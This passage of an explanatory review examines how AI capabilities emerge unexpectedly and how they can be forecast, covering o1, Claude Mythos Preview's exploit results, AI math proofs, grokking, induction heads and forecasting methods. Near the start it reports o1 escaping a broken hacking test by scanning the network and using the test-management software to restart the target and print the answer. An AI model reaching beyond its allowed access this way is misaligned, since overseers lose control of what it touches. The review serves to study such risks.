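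If these results apply generally, much of the capability that seemed to emerge late in reasoning models was already present in the base models, but appeared too rarely for ordinary tests to detect until training made it routine. However, the studies used smaller models and much less reinforcement learning than frontier developers now use, so they are weak evidence about what longer training can add.

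A fault in a test system also led OpenAI to discover o1 behaviour that its usual tests did not cover. The fault stopped the target computer in a hacking exercise from starting. The model scanned the network, found that it could access the software managing the test machines, and used that software to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI judged the behaviour harmless in the o1 system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks, but noted that the model had gained access to more resources than the testers intended and used them to reach its goal.

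### Claude Mythos Preview

In the same 2023 talk, Amodei worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. Three years later, Anthropic made such a model, but it discovered the model's ability within weeks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs during training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use, which began on 24 February. Tests then showed a large leap in cyber skills. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, the company announced that it would give the model only to selected partners for defensive work.

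To break into a system, an attacker needs to find a flaw in the software, called a vulnerability, and then write code that takes advantage of it, called an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, which the company had described a month earlier as much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The researchers asked each model to write exploits for flaws in Firefox. They also ran the models from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale of one to five.

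| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at the two mildest levels | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers, the most severe level | 0 | 10 |

Mild crashes roughly doubled, while working exploits increased ninetyfold. Greater reliability at each step of an exploit could explain the difference, but these counts alone are not enough to confirm it. In a later paper, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote that their greatest concern had been the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks.

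Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The explanation is plausible, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it take much of the same knowledge. But it doesn't rule out indirect training. Anthropic certainly trained the model to program, and programming tasks can include a good deal of work on faulty code. The Anthropic document describes the training data only as a mix of public web text, other public and private datasets, and text from other models, so readers can't tell whether it included security exercises. The evidence supports calling the capability untargeted, but doesn't show that nothing in the training contributed to it.

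Outside evaluators agree that the jump was real, but their results make it look less isolated. Epoch AI concluded from about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the model was a step up, but that performance in the field was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Someone following those results could reasonably have expected a dangerous model before long, without knowing which one it would be.

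Anthropic's staff prompted Mythos Preview with little more than a request to find a vulnerability in a program, and engineers with no security training got working exploits overnight. The model scored close to the maximum on most existing benchmarks, so the team had it search real software for previously unknown flaws. This also ruled out the possibility that it was remembering answers from its training data. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

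### Open mathematical problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A plain square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős found that a carefully spaced square grid gives more, though the number still grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured, and most experts believed, that no arrangement could do much better. Under his conjecture, the number could grow no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows.

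In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which few people had thought relevant to the question. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team had given the model the problem about two weeks earlier.

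Mathematicians were more surprised by the answer than OpenAI was by the model's ability to find it. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research, and it called the progress "not unexpected". It also stressed that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. As with Mythos Preview, that describes what the developer was targeting, and the model may still have been trained on mathematics, which is a common subject for reinforcement learning.

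OpenAI's next major result was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Encouraged by this and by a "step change" in the performance of an internal model, it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They had a solution to Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof, which shows that a flow can break down, and a computer-checked version.

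Credit for the proof is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the two had used OpenAI's coding tool for their drafts. Buckmaster says OpenAI first prompted its model after hearing about their work. He asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on their sessions or had access to them. He says the company told him that the model did not look up user data, and that it gave him no answer when he asked again about training. If their ideas reached the model, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model could do unaided.

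A larger release in October depends less on that dispute. OpenAI tried the internal model on about 4,000 research problems and released findings on hundreds of them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

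At that price, the main obstacle to discovering the capability was that someone had to think of testing it. The internal model could presumably have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in late August, but OpenAI had not yet tried it on the prize problems. The company came to think they were worth trying because of a rumour that other people had succeeded.

### Larger models that fell short

Developers have also expected too much. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI employees had found that the model, then called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks". GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 percent of the AIME mathematics problems, well above GPT-4o's 9.3 percent but far below the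 87.3 percent of o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

GPT-4.5's pretraining does not seem to have failed. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, members of the team said they had met their target of a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, measured by effective compute. OpenAI's later figures, which Mowshowitz discusses, show GPT-4.5 with about the same pretraining loss as GPT-5.5, a much later and more capable model. Even allowing for differences in how the models split text into tokens, the figures suggest that GPT-4.5 was a strong base model that lacked the later training needed to make full use of it. OpenAI could predict the loss but could not tell from it how the finished model would compare with a smaller one trained to reason.

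Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, because they had become better at reproducing what people often write. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, later collected 11 tasks on which performance fell as models grew.

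Larger models did worse on a test called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. Paying $5 for a 90 percent chance of winning $100 is a good decision even if the bet loses. In the solved examples in the prompt, however, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Before GPT-4, larger models were better at picking up this misleading pattern, so they judged the decision by its outcome and got the test questions wrong.

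Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had used about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. As models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, but kept falling on four. They suggest that medium-sized models can follow the distracting pattern and only larger ones can ignore it. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the largest would fail at all 11. A declining score on a dangerous task is therefore poor evidence that the next model will be safe.

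### Sorting the cases

Some of these capabilities surprised their developers because nobody had made a forecast, others because the forecast or expectation was wrong, and others because they were present but nobody had looked for them.

| Case | Kind of surprise | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 translating French | Wrong expectation | OpenAI, in its first evaluation |
| GPT-3 writing Python | No forecast | OpenAI, during training |
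| GPT-3 building websites | Nobody had looked | A user, after release |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Nobody had looked | Mainly Google researchers, after about 20 months |
| Self-correction in R1-Zero | No forecast; perhaps already present | DeepSeek, during training |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | No public forecast | Anthropic, within six weeks of internal use |
| Unit distance proof | General progress expected, but not this result | OpenAI, when it tried the problem |
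| Navier–Stokes proof | Nobody had looked | OpenAI, after hearing a rumour |
| GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect | Trend pointed the wrong way | OpenAI, in its first evaluation |
| GPT-4.5 | Loss as planned, usefulness below expectations | OpenAI and early users, around release |

Few of the capabilities in this list were explicitly forecast. Mowshowitz records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, responded to OpenAI's loss figures by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Taken literally, that is too strong, because OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems. But it fairly describes the capabilities that mattered most here. Developers expected their models to get better at code and mathematics, but apparently did not say in advance when one would write working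 browser exploits or settle a famous conjecture.

Better forecasting could reduce the first two kinds of surprise but would do little about the third. Forecasters have to name the capability they are predicting, and before July 2020 few people would have thought to ask if a text predictor could build a website. Developers can only find such abilities by trying many more inputs, and by retesting old models when someone invents a new technique. The table also understates how common these abilities are, because it can only include those that somebody eventually found.

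## How a capability can form abruptly during training

OpenAI noticed during training that GPT-3 could write Python, and DeepSeek saw R1-Zero begin to correct itself partway through a run. Tests on checkpoints show roughly when such a capability appears, but not what has changed in the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. They have traced a few abrupt changes to their causes, mostly in small language models and in toy models, which are small networks trained on one artificial task.

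Almost all language models are transformers, a type of network made of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern. A circuit is a group of parts of a network that together perform an identifiable computation.

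### Grokking

A model usually improves on its training examples and on new examples at about the same time. In grokking, it masters the training examples early but fails on new ones for a long time, then abruptly gets those right too. Researchers at OpenAI first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on artificial mathematical tasks.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside the network in one such case. Their task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through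 the training set), then rose to nearly 100 percent.

The finished network adds numbers by rotation. It converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the values for a and b using the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines, which give the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by

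cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to almost one full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

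To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they removed the directions in the network that carry all five, it did worse than random guessing. These results are strong evidence that they had found the circuit the network actually uses.

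Once they knew the finished circuit, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. Restricted loss is the error when the network's output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit forms. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output, which shows how well the network could do by memory alone. Together, the two measures divide training into three phases.

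| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training pairs without the key frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall, and excluded loss rises as the network relies less on memory | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The network sheds the memorized answers | Drops suddenly |

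Weight decay, which constantly pushes weights towards zero during training, seems to drive the change. The circuit can solve the task with smaller weights than memorization needs, so training gradually shifts the network towards it. Accuracy on new pairs jumps only in the last phase, when the memorized solution disappears. The circuit was growing for about 8,000 epochs before that, while an ordinary test would have shown no progress.

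This result comes from a toy model and depends on the training conditions. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough training data, performance on training and test pairs improved together. Pretraining uses far more data and usually passes through it only once or a few times, which leaves less room for a long period of pure memorization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that no study has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

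Other studies also provide evidence that a mechanism can form before a model's behaviour changes. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that go through their data only once and so have no memorization phase. Useful internal features build up gradually while performance is still poor, and then the model suddenly masters the task. Barez and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues on language models that learn to fill in missing words. Attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test rose, and suppressing those heads delayed the improvement.

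### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" appears again. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with information about the token before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses these marks to find the token that came after the earlier "Mrs", and makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen.

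*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) argues that induction heads may provide most of a model's in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. Few-shot prompting depends on this ability. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th.

In their models with at least two layers, the difference was under 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of the run. A loss difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high. For the large models, the rise took only 1 or 2 percent of the training run. Induction heads formed during the same period. The overall loss curve also shows a small bump then, though few capabilities have a large enough effect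 to be visible there.

Individual predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared before. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The two changes could have coincided without one causing the other, so the researchers also altered the models. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads, which need two layers, and it never develops much in-context learning. When the researchers gave each head direct access to information about the previous token, one-layer models did develop substantial in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small trained models sharply reduced in-context learning, and almost eliminated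 it in those built only from attention layers.

The researchers studied 34 models and removed single heads more than 50,000 times, but only from small models. For the large models, the evidence is mainly that the two changes happened at about the same time, and the researchers had as few as 15 checkpoints for comparing the timing. They acknowledge that something else might explain both changes, such as the models learning at that point to combine the work of different layers in general.

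Toy models show the timing more exactly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss of small transformers dropped suddenly and their accuracy became nearly perfect as induction circuits formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time before induction heads form in a simplified model grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it.

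A score can jump suddenly even when the parts of the network behind it change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sharp change. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads later turn into another kind of head, which becomes more important for few-shot prompting. A developer that identifies the mechanism behind an ability at an early checkpoint therefore cannot assume that the same mechanism still produces it at the end of training.

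### Tasks that need several skills

Suppose that writing an exploit takes three skills, and that a model learns them 10, 30 and 60 percent of the way through training. The model would fail tests of the whole task until the 60 percent mark, when it learns the last skill. This differs from the 30-step example used earlier to explain the mirage argument, where every step gradually became more reliable. Here the model goes from lacking a necessary skill to having it.

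Some evidence from language models supports this order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned simple tasks, and combinations of them, during pretraining. The models usually learned the combined tasks after their parts. Different models also learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs, where 1 would mean an identical order. The tasks, which included looking up facts, changing the forms of words and elementary reasoning, were far simpler than writing exploits.

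If models learn in jumps, it may seem odd that the loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation. They assume that a model's ability consists of many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which it has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently useful ones first, and their frequencies follow a power law. The k-th skill is useful on a share of the text proportional to

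k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. On the text that needs a given skill, the loss is b before the model learns it and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the loss above a comes only from text that needs the remaining ones. Adding up their frequencies gives

L(n) ≈ a + B × n^−α

where B is another constant. This is a power law, even though the model learned every skill in a single jump. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model. The loss then follows a power law in model size too, as Kaplan and colleagues observed.

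Each jump is too small to see in the total loss. According to the formula, learning the n-th skill removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. If α is 0.4, the hundredth skill removes 0.4 percent of it and the ten-thousandth removes 0.004 percent. A rare skill could therefore matter a great deal for safety and barely change the loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

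Michaud and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in real language when they examined Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with up to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on several skills. Skills that improve gradually could produce the same curves, so the experiment does not show whether language models learn in separate units. According to Barez and colleagues, Kangaslahti and colleagues later grouped training examples with similar loss histories and found abrupt improvements in some groups that were not visible in the overall average.

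How often a skill is useful may not be the only thing that determines when a model learns it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions research on "domino" effects, in which the order a model learns skills depends partly on how those skills build on one another. It also cites evidence that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A developer therefore could not determine when a model learns a skill just by counting relevant examples in the training data.

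By contrast, Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, prove within a mathematical model that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. In their model, understanding a passage takes a few skills drawn at random from a long list. They assume that the scaling laws hold and that a language model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about a passage closely track its reducible loss. Under the scaling law they use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves that loss.

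There are about 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, and no training set could include examples of them all. A model that manages even a tenth of these combinations must be able to combine skills in ways it has never seen. If the theory is right, a developer could not rule out a dangerous combination just because the training data contained no example of it.

Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale. This is consistent with the hypothetical exploit example because they measure competence as an average over random combinations of skills. That average can rise steadily while the model still fails a particular task that depends on one rare skill. Their theorem therefore describes the broad trend better than the arrival of any specific capability.

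### Chance in when a capability appears

Models may learn in a fairly regular order, but the timing can vary between two runs of the same recipe. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, and checkpoints throughout training up to step 143,000.

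One test gave the model a sequence of numbers ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without its last number. The model passed if it considered 9 the most likely continuation. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned this at widely different points in training, and others had not learned it by the end. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

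Three other tests gave similar results. The models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. In individual runs, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create the jump.

To find the cause, they compared the last checkpoint before each jump with the first one after it. They ran the test prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each attention head's pattern. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time with the recorded one. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads that helped most, all together, recovered most of the improvement. No single head was enough, because in the number-repetition test, for instance, the model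 needed one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the number to copy.

The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed to use the right information, but its attention heads were not yet selecting that information. This evidence is causal and comes from real language models, but it covers only specific prompts. Even within one kind of task, different prompts began to work at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would probably rise more gradually than performance on a single prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, different prompts also depended on overlapping but far from identical sets of heads.

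Experiments on toy models suggested why a capability can take a long time to appear and then form suddenly. In one task, each digit of the answer depended on three of 16 digits, and the network had to learn which three to attend to. It made little progress until one or two attention heads learned the right pattern for one digit of the answer, and the loss on that digit then dropped. Different seeds learned the digits in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads towards the correct patterns, the network learned the task almost at once.

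A second task used a simple rule about neighbouring cells in a row. Networks learned the rule when the rows had 256 cells but made no progress in 10,000 steps when the rows had 512, although the rule was no harder. With the same kind of nudge, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length. Networks with more attention heads did better on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This could help explain why larger language models learn such skills earlier and more reliably.

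The results confirm what Zhao and colleagues found when they trained small models on addition, using 200 seeds at each size. A few runs succeeded once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs failed until the networks were larger. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily overestimate the size the task requires. When their 80 copies of a language model split into groups on MMLU, the overall training loss did not reflect the split and varied smoothly around a single peak.

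Larger models can differ more from one another than smaller ones do. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog does bark" into "Does the dog bark?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, so the researchers used test sentences to determine which rule each model had learned. With three layers, most of the 80 models scored around 70 percent because they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 percent but some scored zero. The extra layers allowed a model to learn one rule consistently, and chance helped to determine which one.

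### Small runs as a guide to a frontier run

A frontier run produces only one of the possible outcomes, so an average over small runs can be a poor guide to it. If a capability appears at about step 20,000 in six of ten small runs and at about step 120,000 in the other four, the average is step 60,000, but the capability did not appear near that step in any run. If the capability never appears in some runs, an average over the rest leaves out those failures. The full spread of results is more informative, although a larger model may have a different spread.

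The role of chance is limited, however. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), as reported by Barez and colleagues, found that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, though a few runs differed substantially. Models with up to 13 billion parameters also learn in a similar order, which suggests considerable regularity. A frontier model will almost certainly learn a simple skill such as repeating a sequence whatever its seed, since all ten runs learned it at 160 million parameters.

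The capabilities that matter most for safety are usually ones that only the newest models might have. In the experiments on addition and repetition, results varied most among models barely large enough to learn the task. If the same holds at frontier scale, chance would matter most for the capabilities that a developer is least sure about. This extrapolates from elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend further.

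All of these experiments trained networks to predict text or to solve an artificial task with known answers, so their results don't show how much the arrival of a capability would vary between RL runs that reward whole solutions.

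## How well new capabilities can be forecast

Most methods for forecasting a capability take measurements from weaker models and extend the trend to a stronger one. They differ in what they measure, which affects how early a forecast is possible and which capabilities it can cover. Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models with different capabilities, so even a good method may give only a range.

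### GPT-4's programming score

Besides GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI forecast how the model would do on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems on which GPT-3 had scored zero. It recorded the forecast before training ended, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The measure was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. Across a set of problems, OpenAI found that

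−(average of ln(pass rate)) ≈ αC⁻ᵏ

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the small models. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the right-hand side, because 1,000^−0.1 is about 0.5. Halving a logarithm is the same as taking a square root, so a pass rate of 1 percent would become 10 percent.

The formula cannot be used when a model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

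This was a real forecast over a very large range of compute, but it covered only problems that the small models could already solve occasionally. A safety team would be more interested in the problems OpenAI left out. OpenAI also did not publish its method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and it named one test, Hindsight Neglect, on which a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

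### Forecasting from other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models to fit a curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used the scores of 77 existing base models, from 21 families, on eight standard benchmarks. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest, so three combined scores captured about 97 percent of the variation. The first was a general score, close to an average of all the benchmarks, that captured nearly 80 percent. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

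To forecast performance on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three scores to weaker models' accuracy on the task, then used it to predict stronger models' accuracy. In the main test, they fitted the curve to 47 models, each trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and checked it on 30 larger ones.

The method worked on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse, because some model families get more capability out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts held up when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The same approach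 used weaker models' scores to predict GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps.

The method converts some test scores into others. To use it on a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer must first predict that model's benchmark scores, for example from the trend in the developer's earlier models. Some of the weaker models must also score at least slightly above chance on the new task. Berti and colleagues describe a related method by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used simpler tasks as stand-ins for a harder one. Zhang and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not completely unpredictable.

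Predicting results from benchmark scores could be most useful where the test is slow and expensive, as in trials of whether a model helps people cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing people's performance with a model by their performance without it, then using past trials to relate this ratio to benchmark scores. A developer could then estimate the ratio for a new model from its benchmark scores, and run new trials only as spot checks or when the forecast is worrying. This requires good past trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that many existing ones had too few participants or no proper control group.

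### Fine-tuning models that score at chance

When every available model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of pretraining than models that had only a prompt, and more examples moved the starting point earlier still. The forecast has four steps:

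1. Take several checkpoints of a small model that scores at chance when prompted.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, estimate the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise.
4. Extend the trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt.

They describe the trend with the formula

E(D) = k(ln D)ᵃ + c

where D is the number of examples, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and k, a and c are constants fitted to the results. They fitted it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks they predicted the starting point to within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast.

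| Benchmark | Subject | Compute at emergence, compared with the best model used for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

OpenAI aimed for a tenfold increase in effective compute between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so even a fourfold lead covers less than one such step. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also matter a lot. Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's Llama 2 models, which almost always failed a hard programming benchmark called APPS, would start to succeed once the loss fell by about another 0.15. They calculated that this would take about 325 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast. At the forecast scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would mean roughly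 a threefold difference in model size.

They tested the method only on models that differed mainly in size and amount of training data. They expect it to work less well for agents that must combine many skills, since fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may not improve every skill. They also don't know why fine-tuning works. It may make an ability develop sooner, or it may bring out one that the model already has.

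### Very low success rates

A model that seems unable to do a task may actually succeed once in thousands of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a success rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
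| 30,000 | 95% |

If a model succeeds at a task about once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts will record no successes 99 percent of the time. If the next model succeeded ten times as often, the same test would still probably record none, and the developer would miss the improvement.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured very low success rates by testing models many times on the same question. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer a question repeatedly until it gets one or two answers right or reaches about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. They found that small models with apparent scores of zero sometimes succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and that this rate rose steadily with model size.

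The steady rise follows from the scaling law for loss, by the same reasoning as in the mirage argument. If the loss on every token falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, then

success rate ≈ exp(−cN^−α)

where c and α are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, with model size in place of compute.

Hu and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then forecast the results of one with 2.4 billion. In one series of models, they predicted a HumanEval success rate of 5.987 percent, and the actual rate was 5.990 percent. Their other forecasts were less accurate. On a task of naming films from emoji, they predicted a rate of 0.31 percent, which was about a fifth too high. All these forecasts were short extrapolations, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the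 largest model in the fit.

Some abilities also improved faster than the formula predicts. The researchers gave the models eight tasks that required learning deliberately unusual patterns from the prompt. On five, performance accelerated as the models grew, so a curve fitted to the smallest models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

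The need to get several steps right doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits performance. They suggest instead that a network may contain two circuits for the same task, one of which improves faster and eventually takes over. This explanation fits the curves better, but they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

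PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any small improvement. It also needs a quick way to check answers, and running so many attempts can be too expensive. A program can test thousands of short pieces of code cheaply, but if an agent took hours over a task and each attempt cost $10, 30,000 attempts would cost $300,000.

### Rare behaviour after release

A model that rarely does something harmful will have many more chances to do it after release than in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen when a model answers far more queries than its developer can test. They estimate the probability that a response to each test query will show the behaviour, then examine how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

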